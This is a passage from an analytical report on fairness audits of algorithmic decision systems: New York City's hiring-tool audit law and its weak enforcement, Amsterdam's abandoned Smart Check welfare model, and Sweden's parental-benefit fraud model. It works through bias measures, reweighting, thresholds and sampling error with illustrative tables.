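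Investigators took the names of the 32 companies from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had made some effort to comply. The comparison therefore doesn't cover companies that published no audit. It does show that two official reviewers can reach very different conclusions from the same documents, and that public records do little good if the regulator reads them superficially.

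The department mostly waited for complaints and received few. When the Comptroller's staff tested 311, the city's information line, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Few applicants had received a notice that a tool had assessed them, so they were unlikely to complain.

Wright and colleagues had argued that the department relied on complaints because the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller disagreed and found that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it.

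In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its approach. The lack of complaints is weak support for that view because most test calls were misrouted. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it refused to research why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It also declined to investigate all 17 potential violations fully, although it might review some, so it is unclear how many were actual violations.

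### Enforcement in 2026

The department has since become more ambitious under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The city has given him more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine set out an AI strategy in October that emphasises enforcing existing laws.

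These are signs of greater capacity, but not yet evidence of results under Local Law 144. WilmerHale lists pricing, subscriptions and customer service among the department's priorities, alongside algorithmic decisions. There is no clear sign that anyone was fined in 2026 for a missing or defective hiring audit, although a private settlement might leave no public record.

Federal support for the law behind the four-fifths rule has weakened. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment practices that have a "disparate impact", the US counterpart of indirect discrimination. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that the Trump administration is attacking this protection. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces it. Rejected applicants can still sue under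 Title VII, but a low ratio is less likely to prompt a federal investigation. This matters in New York because Local Law 144 leaves the consequences of an audit to other laws.

### Whether hiring changed

In response to an audit, an employer might stop using a tool, change it, or change how recruiters use its scores. Employers might also keep a tool but describe its role differently to avoid the law. There is very little evidence of how often employers have done any of these things.

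No published research documents an employer that dropped a tool because of an audit. Of the 25 reports that Gerchick's team found for 2023, only 13 were followed by a new one in 2024. Some of the other 12 employers or providers may have dropped their tools, but others may have missed the annual deadline, moved the report, or not yet been due for a new audit when the search ended in November 2024. Employers and auditors also replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, so anyone who had not saved the first version could not compare them.

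Relabelling is plausible for the reasons already given. DLA Piper recommends that employers work with a lawyer to analyse how they weigh each tool's output and whether the law applies. Employers need that analysis to comply, but they could also use it to avoid the law's requirements. No study has counted how many employers changed a tool's stated role, or how many did so without changing how recruiters worked.

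It is just as hard to tell whether providers altered their tools, even by comparing the 13 pairs of reports from 2023 and 2024. Some of the later reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones, while others combined old and new records. Few reports gave a version number or other detail that would reveal a change to the software. If a ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85, the provider might have improved the tool, or the auditor might have pooled data from different employers.

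Providers and auditors have made stronger claims. One provider wrote that its audit ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, yet the public version did not state how many applicants were in each group or how many had missing information. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on any point. Such statements show how companies present their audits to customers but are not evidence that hiring became fairer.

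The law was also meant to let applicants use the notices and audits to avoid unfair tools. Only 3% of the employers' websites had notices, so few applicants could have done this. Those who did find an audit had nothing to compare it with, because no law requires employers to publish how fairly their human recruiters treat people.

The law's documented effects are therefore on information rather than hiring. It has created a market with at least 11 auditors and made public the names of some employers and tools, along with figures that outsiders can check. Researchers used those figures to find the random scores, the identical results and the missing applicants. Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. To find out, investigators would need selection rates for the same employers before and after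 their first audit, as well as rates for employers that decided they did not need an audit.

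## Amsterdam's welfare screening model

Amsterdam's records show what the city did after finding bias in its welfare screening model, whereas nobody can tell what most New York employers did after reading their audits. The city built the model to screen applications for welfare benefits, found that it was biased, corrected it, tried it on live applications in 2023 and dropped it when the results were poor. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit group of investigative journalists, asked for the records in January 2023, and the city immediately handed over code and internal documents. Lighthouse then designed its own tests of the model, and the city ran them on its own data.

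### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to the investigations department. Investigators may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, and payments may be delayed during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), which Lighthouse reported with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

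The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019. It wanted the model to replace the caseworker's first selection, so that investigators would open fewer cases and find problems in a larger share of them. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. It also wanted to avoid another scandal like the one over childcare benefits, in which the national government used an algorithm to look for fraud and the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants.

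Other welfare agencies had done much less checking. Lighthouse Reports described in an earlier investigation how Rotterdam scored welfare recipients using data on their mental health history, relationships and languages. The city told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Lighthouse ran such tests and found bias against women, parents and non-native Dutch speakers, among others. Rotterdam eventually suspended the system. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias either.

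### Fifteen inputs and a score

Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, including their assets, the number of addresses on file and whether they had applied for benefits before. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which learns how much each input raises or lowers the risk, then adds up the effects to produce a score. Staff can therefore see why one applicant scored higher than another. For instance, they could see whether a long list of addresses added a lot to the score. But they would still have to compare results by group to learn whether that input worked against migrants.

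An application scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator. The model had learned from 3,400 past investigations which applications were "investigation-worthy", a label that covers honest mistakes as well as fraud. A member of staff still made the final decision on each benefit, including for flagged applications.

### Approval from advisers, opposition from recipients

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. After three meetings with the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, the city had cut the number of inputs and removed age at the council's suggestion. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was "disproportionate" because only around 3%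 of applications were fraudulent.

No bias test could have answered this objection, because it does not concern differences between groups. It resembles the Court of Justice's questions in CHEZ about whether fraud was common enough to justify the electricity company's high meters. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also opposed the project. He warned that a correction for migrants as a whole might leave migrant women worse off, and that such combined effects would be hard to detect.

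The city's later account of the consultation is much more positive. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* cites Smart Check as an example of citizens providing "valuable input". The guidelines mention that the city later discontinued the algorithm, but not that the council had asked the city to do so. Anyone relying on this summary would conclude that the consultation had gone well.

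### Different measures, different victims

Lighthouse published these results for the first version of the model. The last column divides the non-Dutch figure by the Dutch one.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% | 1.53 |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | 1.70 |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | 1.29 |
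| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | 0.84 |

On the first three measures, non-Dutch applicants were worse off. Among applicants whose applications were in order, the model flagged 44% of those without Dutch nationality and 26% of those with it. On the false discovery rate, Dutch applicants were worse off, because a larger share of their flags were wrong. Someone who looked only at flagged applications might have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people.

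Dividing a group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the share of the group whose applications were in order, which is 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others. The remaining 47% and 60% had been labelled investigation-worthy. These proportions are far higher than among ordinary welfare applicants, so the percentages in the table do not describe daily practice. The model caught 59% of the investigation-worthy applications from non-Dutch people but only 44% of those from Dutch people, so it was more likely to miss a Dutch applicant with a real problem.

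### Why the city chose the false positive share

Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share, the proportion of all people in a group who are wrongly flagged. The city reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so no group should bear more of that burden than another. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that measure too focused on the model's efficiency.

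The choice of the false positive share fits the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), which contains a decision tree developed at the University of Chicago. The user first decides whether to compare selection rates or errors. If errors matter most, the user then considers whether the labels can be trusted, and then whether the intervention punishes or helps people. For a punitive intervention, the tree leads to the false positive share if the user is concerned about everyone in a group, whatever their true status. This measure also needs less data than the false positive rate.

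One step on that route was questionable because Amsterdam chose a measure that depends on correct labels, despite admitting that its labelling was prone to subjective interpretation. Users who do not trust their labels are supposed to set aside error measures and consider whether a decision would change if a person's sensitive characteristics were different.

The false positive share also made the gap look smaller. Non-Dutch applicants had a 70% higher false positive rate but only a 29% higher false positive share, because a smaller proportion of them had applications that were in order and could be wrongly flagged. If the city had reduced their false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.70% with the labels unchanged, non-Dutch applicants whose applications were in order would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for their Dutch counterparts.

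### Reweighting the training data

The city first tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch people were about 30% more likely than Dutch people to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

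The city had also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. Their bias was the opposite of the model's, with women and Dutch nationals more likely to be investigated needlessly. By the city's own measure, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers it was meant to replace.

To correct this, the city gave some past cases more influence over the model than others. In the standard version of the technique, a data scientist works out how many cases would have each combination of nationality and label if the two were unrelated, then divides that number by the actual count to get a weight. In an invented training set of 1,000 cases, for example, 510 are investigation-worthy.

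| Cases | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 270 | 306 | 1.13 |
| Western, in order | 330 | 294 | 0.89 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 204 | 0.85 |
| Non-Western, in order | 160 | 196 | 1.23 |

Before weighting, 45% of the Western cases and 60% of the non-Western ones are investigation-worthy; afterwards, 51% of each group are. The data scientist then retrains the model. An input that had been useful mainly because it indicated nationality now predicts the label less well, so the model should rely on it less. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in these directions, but its numbers were different.

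After reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, which was the measure the city had chosen to correct. But the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Lighthouse calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is too strong where a correction removes avoidable errors. Reweighting doesn't remove errors in that way, because it changes which cases the model learns most from without adding any information about them.

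Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than people without children before the correction, and reweighting widened the gap. The city did not notice this, and after the journalists published their findings, a spokesperson said that the bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Parenthood is also missing from the handbook's list of about 20 protected characteristics, although the list includes pregnancy and civil status. Since most single parents are women, a penalty for parents could amount to indirect sex discrimination, which a comparison of all women with all men might not reveal.

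Nationality was an imperfect choice too. A Dutch citizen born in Amsterdam to Moroccan parents counts as Dutch, so equal results by nationality would not prove that the model treated people of Moroccan origin fairly. The childcare benefits scandal had harmed many families in this position.

### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 incoming applications through the reweighted model. This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. Both gaps were the reverse of those in the first model, which had disadvantaged men and non-Dutch people.

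The model also failed at its main task. It increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. It had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's earlier internal tests. Because the model had replaced caseworkers in selecting applications to investigate, the city had no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare with the new gaps.

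### Too many flags

The city trained Smart Check on people who had already raised enough suspicion to be investigated. More than half of those cases were investigation-worthy, while caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse therefore believes the threshold of 0.56 was too low.

Suppose, for illustration, that half the training cases were worth investigating and that the model's scores were accurate probabilities for a population with that same share. A score of 0.56 would then mean a 56% chance that an application was worth investigating, or odds of about 1.27:1. If only 7% of ordinary applications are worth investigating, the starting odds fall from 1:1 to 0.075:1. The odds for the same application then fall to 0.096:1, a probability of about 9%. To select applications with a real 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

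The mismatch in the pilot was probably milder than this, since the model still found problem cases about as well as caseworkers did. The 7% is also the share that caseworkers flagged, and the true share of applications worth investigating could be higher. But the calculation shows how a model can perform well on past investigations and still flag far too many people in daily use, and why the threshold would have been easy to fix.

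A low threshold does not explain the reversal of the gaps as easily. Changing the threshold can shift the balance between groups if their scores are distributed differently, but Lighthouse found no simple reason why it should turn a disadvantage for migrants into one for Dutch applicants. Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality. The applicants may also have changed, since the earlier test covered a period of the Covid-19 pandemic and the pilot did not. The city's handbook had warned that patterns from one period may not hold in another.

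### Labels that depend on who is judging

The findings of past investigations are unreliable if the investigators were biased. If caseworkers had wrongly found fault with migrants more often, the model would learn to rate migrants' applications as riskier. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, which the city consulted, described this danger to the journalists. The bias test has the same weakness, because it uses human judgements to decide which flags were wrong.

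That can even reverse the result. Suppose a model flags applications from 100 of 500 Dutch applicants and 100 of 500 non-Dutch applicants, and 50 of the flagged applications in each group really deserve investigation. Staff judge the Dutch applications correctly, but they judge the non-Dutch applications more harshly and find fault with 60.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 |
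| Really investigation-worthy | 50 | 50 |
| Judged investigation-worthy | 50 | 60 |
| Recorded as wrongly flagged | 50 | 40 |

The audit would show that Dutch applicants were 25% more likely to be wrongly flagged, even though the model treated both groups equally and the staff were biased against non-Dutch people. The same effect could explain why caseworkers also appeared harder on Dutch nationals.

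Nobody has shown that this happened in Amsterdam, but it is a reasonable suspicion. In a 2024 draft letter, *Afdoening motie* ("Response to a motion"), the Municipality of Amsterdam acknowledged that earlier research for the city had found discrimination and racism within its organisation. The city could test this explanation by giving two reviewers the same applications, with names and nationalities removed for one of them. A random sample of applications would also have let it check people the model had not flagged.

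### Could the reversal be chance?

With nearly 1,600 applications, some differences between groups will arise by chance. An exact test would use the counts in the pilot's confusion matrices, which Lighthouse has published, but the total is enough for a rough estimate.

If half the applicants were women and the 22% gap refers to the false positive share, the certainty of the gap depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged.

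| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.2% | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| 20% | 24.4% | 1.22 | 1.01 to 1.47 |
| 30% | 36.6% | 1.22 | 1.06 to 1.40 |

A ratio of 1 means no difference between women and men. Chance could easily have produced the gap if the model wrongly flagged 10% of men, but probably did not if it wrongly flagged 30%; the threshold is about 18%. Caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in total, so the model would have had to flag several times as many people as they did before the gap became statistically convincing.

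The nationality gap is harder to judge this way. If 30% of the applicants were non-Dutch and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, Dutch applicants would have to be about 36% more likely to be wrongly flagged before the gap exceeded ordinary sampling error. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of non-Dutch applicants, a gap of about 23% would be enough. Lighthouse describes the actual gap as substantial.

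Lighthouse also compared results on eight characteristics. Even if a model treated everyone equally, eight independent comparisons would have a 34% chance of producing at least one apparently significant gap. The real chance is lower because several characteristics overlap, such as being under 30 and being under 40. Most of the gaps also reversed together, which is less likely to happen by chance than a single reversal.

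The evidence that women were worse off under Smart Check is therefore weak on its own, and the evidence about nationality is somewhat stronger. But the city had expected the correction to remove the bias, and after three months of live use it could not show that the correction had worked. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. That uncertainty would count against the model under a rule like the one in the draft European standard, which requires a provider to show that its system is acceptable.

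### The public register

Dutch public bodies describe their algorithms in a national online register. The Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the city ended the project. It marks the algorithm as out of use but still presents expectations from before the pilot as findings.

| Register entry | Results of the pilot |
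|---|---|
| The model treats groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics | Women and Dutch nationals were wrongly flagged more often |
| It identifies applications worth investigating better than staff do | It was barely better than caseworkers |
| Fewer people face an unnecessary investigation | The number of investigations rose |

The first claim was based on a real bias analysis and may have been accurate when the city wrote it. The pilot did not strictly disprove it, because the city could no longer compare the model with caseworkers. But the entry omits the pilot's results and the reason the project ended. A resident who looked up Smart Check today would probably conclude that Amsterdam had abandoned a fair and effective system.

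The entry even gives different dates for the pilot, April to July 2023. It does provide the model's purpose, the kinds of data it used, the steps staff took after a flag, and a link to the data protection assessment. Other entries contain less. The Municipality of Amsterdam lists a face comparison system as "impactful" and in use, but the field for impact assessments is empty.

The EU's database for high-risk systems could develop the same problem, since it will not require test results. A simple remedy would be to make organisations date every fairness claim and add results from live use, including for systems they have withdrawn.

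### The decision to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". De Koning and others had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

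The measurements influenced this decision. Without results by group, the city would have known only that investigations had increased, and it might have raised the threshold and carried on. If it had relied on the tests from before the pilot, its file would have shown that it had found and corrected a bias. Political pressure mattered too, since the earlier scandals had made any sign of discrimination hard to defend. The city council had learned of the project only in March 2023, so it had little say until the model was almost ready.

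After ending the pilot, Amsterdam went back to selection by caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said the city had avoided addressing this bias by returning to the old process. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

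The Municipality of Amsterdam listed its safeguards against biased caseworkers in a draft letter of 2024. A second person checks each decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the city does not ask applicants about their religion or origin. None of these safeguards measures whether outcomes differ between groups. The draft did not discuss the lessons of Smart Check, though its writer had left a note to consider adding a reference to the pilot analysis.

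Amsterdam could reasonably have stopped Smart Check on performance alone, because it caused more investigations without finding problems much more reliably. The case for stopping it because of bias is less complete, since nobody knows whether it was more or less biased than the caseworkers who replaced it.

### Results the city could not reproduce

European data protection law prevented the city from giving journalists the records of individual applicants. Lighthouse Reports instead sent its tests to city staff, who ran them and returned totals by group. The staff did this for three sets of data and for the model before and after reweighting. Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind to the journalists' knowledge. The journalists had to trust the city not to alter the figures, but the results largely matched the city's unpublished internal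 reports.

When city staff repeated parts of their analysis, they could not recreate the original split of the data into training and test cases. Their figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same.

This matters because a model usually performs better on cases it was trained on, so the repeated results may look too good if some training cases end up in the new test set. The AI Act will require providers to keep dated and signed test reports, but to make a test repeatable, they would also have to keep the exact version of the model, the code and a record of which cases they used for testing. Amsterdam was unusually open and well prepared, yet its staff could not reproduce the original analysis just a few years later.

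## Sweden's benefit fraud model

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, investigated some parents at random as well as those its fraud model picked. Amsterdam never checked a random sample of welfare applications, so it could not tell how often each group's applications really had problems. In 2018 an inspectorate used the Swedish results to show that the model treated groups unequally, and in 2024 journalists reached the same conclusion from the same records. The agency rejected the inspectorate's finding and kept using the model until the summer of 2025.

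### A score for parents of sick children

Temporary parental benefit compensates parents who stay home from work to care for a sick child. About 978,000 people applied for it in 2017. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency introduced its machine-learning system in 2013. The system gives each applicant a risk score, and the highest scores automatically trigger an investigation by staff who look for deliberate fraud.

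Outsiders know little else about how the model worked because the agency refused to release its code or even a list of the information it used. They therefore cannot check whether it scored parents on their sex or country of birth, or on proxies for them.

The Inspectorate for Social Security (ISF), an independent public body that supervises the agency, examined the model's results in 2018. It compared each group's share of the mistakes in a random sample with its share of the mistakes the model found. If women make half of all mistakes but account for 58% of those the model finds, the model catches a larger share of women's mistakes than of men's. The inspectorate concluded that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment", as Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* recounts.

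The agency replied that it was unclear whether these measures were "accepted ways of testing equal treatment". This objection was reasonable, since no law prescribed a test and different measures can give different answers. But the agency could have published results from another measure, and it did not. Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes a 2020 note in which the agency's own data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal, but the agency kept the model.

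### The data the inspectorate released

Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet first asked the agency for information in October 2021. It refused nearly all their requests over the next three years, including one for the data behind the 2018 report. The journalists then asked the inspectorate, which gave them the same data set.

The dataset covers 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017 and records whether investigators found a mistake in each application. The agency selected 1,047 of them at random and used the model to select the other 5,082. The journalists received separate versions of the data for sex, income, education, country of birth and foreign background. They could not link these versions to examine combined groups, such as women with a foreign background.

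A person has a "foreign background" if they or both of their parents were born abroad. This is a better measure than Amsterdam's, which counted the Dutch-born children of Moroccan parents as Dutch. It is still crude, because it puts people with roots in Norway in the same group as people with roots in Somalia.

### What the random sample adds

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for the benefit. The numbers below are invented, but they produce roughly the same ratios between women and men as the Swedish data.

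| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who made a mistake | 200 | 200 |
| Selected by the model | 90 | 60 |
| Selected, mistake found | 54 | 39 |
| Selected, no mistake found | 36 | 21 |

Women made 54 (58%) of the 93 mistakes found among the people the model selected, partly because it selected more women. These results can't show how many mistakes were missed among the 940 men it didn't select. An official who saw only the last three rows might still conclude that women make more mistakes and that the model is right to select more of them.

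The official can answer that question with a random sample, because people's scores do not affect their chances of being selected. If investigators find mistakes in 20% of the women's applications and 20% of the men's, the two groups probably make mistakes about equally often. The official can then see that the model missed 161 of the 200 men and 146 of the 200 women who had made mistakes.

Lighthouse also used the sample to estimate false positive rates. It first estimated how many people in each group had made no mistake. For example, men made up 43.94% of the random sample, which implies about 430,000 male applicants. Lighthouse multiplied this number by the share of men in the sample who had made no mistake.

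In the example, the false positive rate is 4.5% for women and 2.6% for men. The real rates were far lower, because the model selected only about one applicant in 190. A parent was therefore unlikely to be investigated, but among parents who had done nothing wrong, women were still more likely to be investigated than men.

Random selection does not correct biased judgements, which may have distorted Amsterdam's results. The comparison would also mislead if investigators examined the applications selected by the model more thoroughly than those selected at random. The sample is fairly small, but with about 590 women and 460 men, and mistakes in roughly a fifth of applications, it can measure the difference between women's and men's mistake rates to within about five percentage points. That is precise enough to test whether mistakes alone explain why women were 1.5 times as likely to be selected,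 because women would then have to make mistakes about 1.5 times as often as men, a gap of nearly eight points.

### Results that point in different directions

Lighthouse compared the groups on several measures. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

| Groups compared | Selection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women's 1.5 times as high | Women's 1.7 times as high | Men's 1.08 times as high |
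| Foreign and Swedish background | Foreign 2.5 times as high | Foreign 2.4 times as high | Foreign 1.20 times as high |
| No degree and degree | No degree 3.3 times as high | No degree 3 times as high | No degree 1.19 times as high |
| Income below and above the median | Lower income 3 times as high | Lower income 3 times as high | Lower income 1.09 times as high |

The evidence is clearest for women, and no measure in the table favours them. The model selected women more often than men, although the random sample showed that they made no more mistakes. Among people who had done nothing wrong, it also flagged women more often. It was less often right about women than about men.

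For the other three comparisons, the measures give conflicting results. Among parents who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as those with a Swedish background, but flags for people with a foreign background were more often correct. The agency could have cited this higher precision as evidence that it did not investigate them on weaker grounds.

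The random sample weakens this defence. People with a foreign background, people without a degree and people with lower incomes each made up a larger share of the model's selections, and of the mistakes it found, than of the mistakes in the random sample. Among parents who had made a mistake, the model was more likely to miss those with a Swedish background, a degree or a higher income, so differences in how often groups made mistakes do not fully explain its selections.

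The largest gaps are by education and income, which are not protected characteristics under Sweden's Discrimination Act. They could still matter legally if they act as proxies for ethnic origin, but the journalists could not test this without the model's inputs or data that combine the characteristics.

The agency might also have argued that the model was meant to detect deliberate fraud and that women's mistakes were more often deliberate. The data cannot settle this because they do not separate fraud from honest mistakes, but older evidence gives the argument little support. *Excess use of temporary parental benefit* (Engström, Hesselius and Persson, 2007) uses a randomised experiment on the same benefit in 2006 to estimate that excess use made up 19% of women's total use and 28% of men's. That difference is in the opposite direction from the model's selections, although the figures are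 shares of use rather than of people, and the experiment took place seven years before the agency introduced the model.

### The agency's own fairness procedure

After the inspectorate's report, the agency designed its own procedure for checking equal treatment. Lighthouse obtained a description of it through a freedom-of-information request. The agency confirmed that it used the procedure but would not release any results or say how often it had done so.

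In the first step, the agency compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selected. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points. If it passes, the agency makes no adjustment and does no further tests for that group.

These limits are very wide. A group that makes up 50% of applicants could make up 80% of those investigated, four times as many as everyone else, and still pass. The other applicants would fail the test, however, because their share would have fallen to 20%, less than half of what it was. If the agency tests both groups, as Lighthouse did, the larger share must therefore stay below 75%, or three times the smaller one. Women made up 56% of the random sample, so by the same reasoning they could make up almost 78% of those investigated. Lighthouse describes this as nearly four times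 as many women as men.

Since groups differ in size, it is more useful to compare each person's chance of selection.

| Group's share of applicants | Highest share of those investigated, just below | Chance of selection compared with everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 2.3 times |
| 30% | 60% | 3.5 times |
| 50% | 75% | 3.0 times |
| 75% | 87.5% | 2.3 times |

Members of a group could be up to about 3.5 times as likely to be investigated as everyone else without either side failing. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio of 1.25 would be a warning sign.

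If a group fails the first step, the agency compares the group's share of the people selected with its share of the mistakes found. The group fails this second step if the two shares differ by more than ten percentage points. Suppose the model selects 500 women and 500 men, and investigators find mistakes in 200 of the women's cases and 300 of the men's. Women make up 50% of those selected and 40% of the mistakes found. The difference is exactly ten points, so they pass, even though 60% of the women were wrongly flagged, compared with 40% of the men. A group that makes up 8% of those selected would pass even if every flag against it were wrong, because the difference would be only eight points.

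If a group fails both steps, a unit in the agency's legal department decides whether the model can go into use anyway.

Lighthouse applied the first two steps to the 2017 data. Only the group with higher education failed the first step, because its share had halved, and every group passed the second. Under the procedure, the agency could have kept the model unchanged.

The figures for women show how easily this happened. If women were 1.5 times as likely as men to be selected, their share rose from 56% of the random sample to about 66% of the model's choices, an increase of ten points. The procedure allows 30. Women made up about 64% of the mistakes the model found, so the difference in the second step was about two points.

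Lighthouse also criticises the procedure for ignoring combined groups and for skipping the second step whenever a group passes the first. A model could select women and men equally often but be wrong about women far more often, and the agency would not check for this. The agency also uses the random sample to count how many applicants are women, but not to find out whether women make more mistakes, which it would need to know to justify selecting more of them.

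The draft European standard for managing bias would require a provider to set its limits before testing, and the Swedish agency could have met that requirement with these limits. Its file would then have contained a written procedure, fixed limits and a passing result. The pass would have meant very little, but a reader would have had to work out what the limits allowed to see that.

### The defence that a person decides

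The agency did not dispute Lighthouse's results, but argued that selection for investigation is not a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. In November 2024 it also told Computer Weekly that people entitled to the benefit would receive it whether or not the model had flagged them.

However, an investigation does harm before anyone makes a decision. It can delay payment, and the journalists spoke to parents who had been left without money for essentials. Even an investigator who cleared every blameless parent could not undo the delay, or correct the model's failure to select men who had made mistakes, because the investigator would never see those applications.

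The agency's argument that an investigation is no disadvantage is also hard to reconcile with its decision to test for equal treatment. When Lighthouse raised this, the agency said only that testing was "appropriate". In CHEZ, the Court of Justice held that a particular disadvantage need not be serious, so a court could accept that investigations are usually brief and still require the agency to justify choosing women more often.

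### Secrecy and the estimate of fraud

The agency's usual reason for withholding information was that fraudsters could use it to avoid detection. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some of the model's inputs secret. For example, if parents knew that claiming on a Monday raised their score, some might claim on another day.

This argument is much weaker for results by group. A man cannot lower his score just by knowing that the model selects fewer men, and parents cannot change where they were born. The inspectorate had already published such results for 2017, and the agency never explained what harm this had done. As an experiment, the journalists asked for figures already published in the agency's annual reports, and the agency refused to provide those too, calling them confidential.

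Secrecy also made it harder to check how much fraud there was. The agency estimated that it wrongly paid out SEK 1.3 billion (€113 million) a year in temporary parental benefit and that SEK 800 million of this went to parents who cheated. To reach the second figure, it checked a random sample of applications and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of them. It then counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud, without investigating whether the parent meant to cheat.

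Raising the cut-off from two days to four reduces the share of applications with mistakes that count as fraud from nearly a quarter to just over 6%. Försäkringskassan wrote in *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2023), a report on wrong payments, that all assumptions behind its estimates were clearly defined, traceable and replicable. But it refused to tell the journalists why it had chosen two days, again because the answer might help fraudsters.

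Court records suggest a lower level of proven fraud. The agency investigated 5,520 suspected cases in this benefit in 2022 and referred 1,686 to the police. The following year, prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases. About 24% ended in a conviction (166) or a plea bargain (83). Intent is hard to prove, so some of the other parents may also have cheated. But the scale of fraud matters to the legal case for the model, as it did for the electricity meters in CHEZ.

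### An inspection that ended without a ruling

Lighthouse and Svenska Dagbladet published their findings in November 2024. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection on 19 June 2025 and cited Lighthouse's article as one of its reasons. IMY's opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), contains questions about which personal data the agency used, how any AI system worked and whether the agency had carried out a data protection impact assessment, but none about differences between groups. IMY planned to send more detailed questions later.

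On 5 September the agency replied that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case on 18 November because the processing it had meant to examine had ended. *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY's closing decision, contains no finding on whether the model was lawful and does not show whether the agency had ever written an impact assessment.

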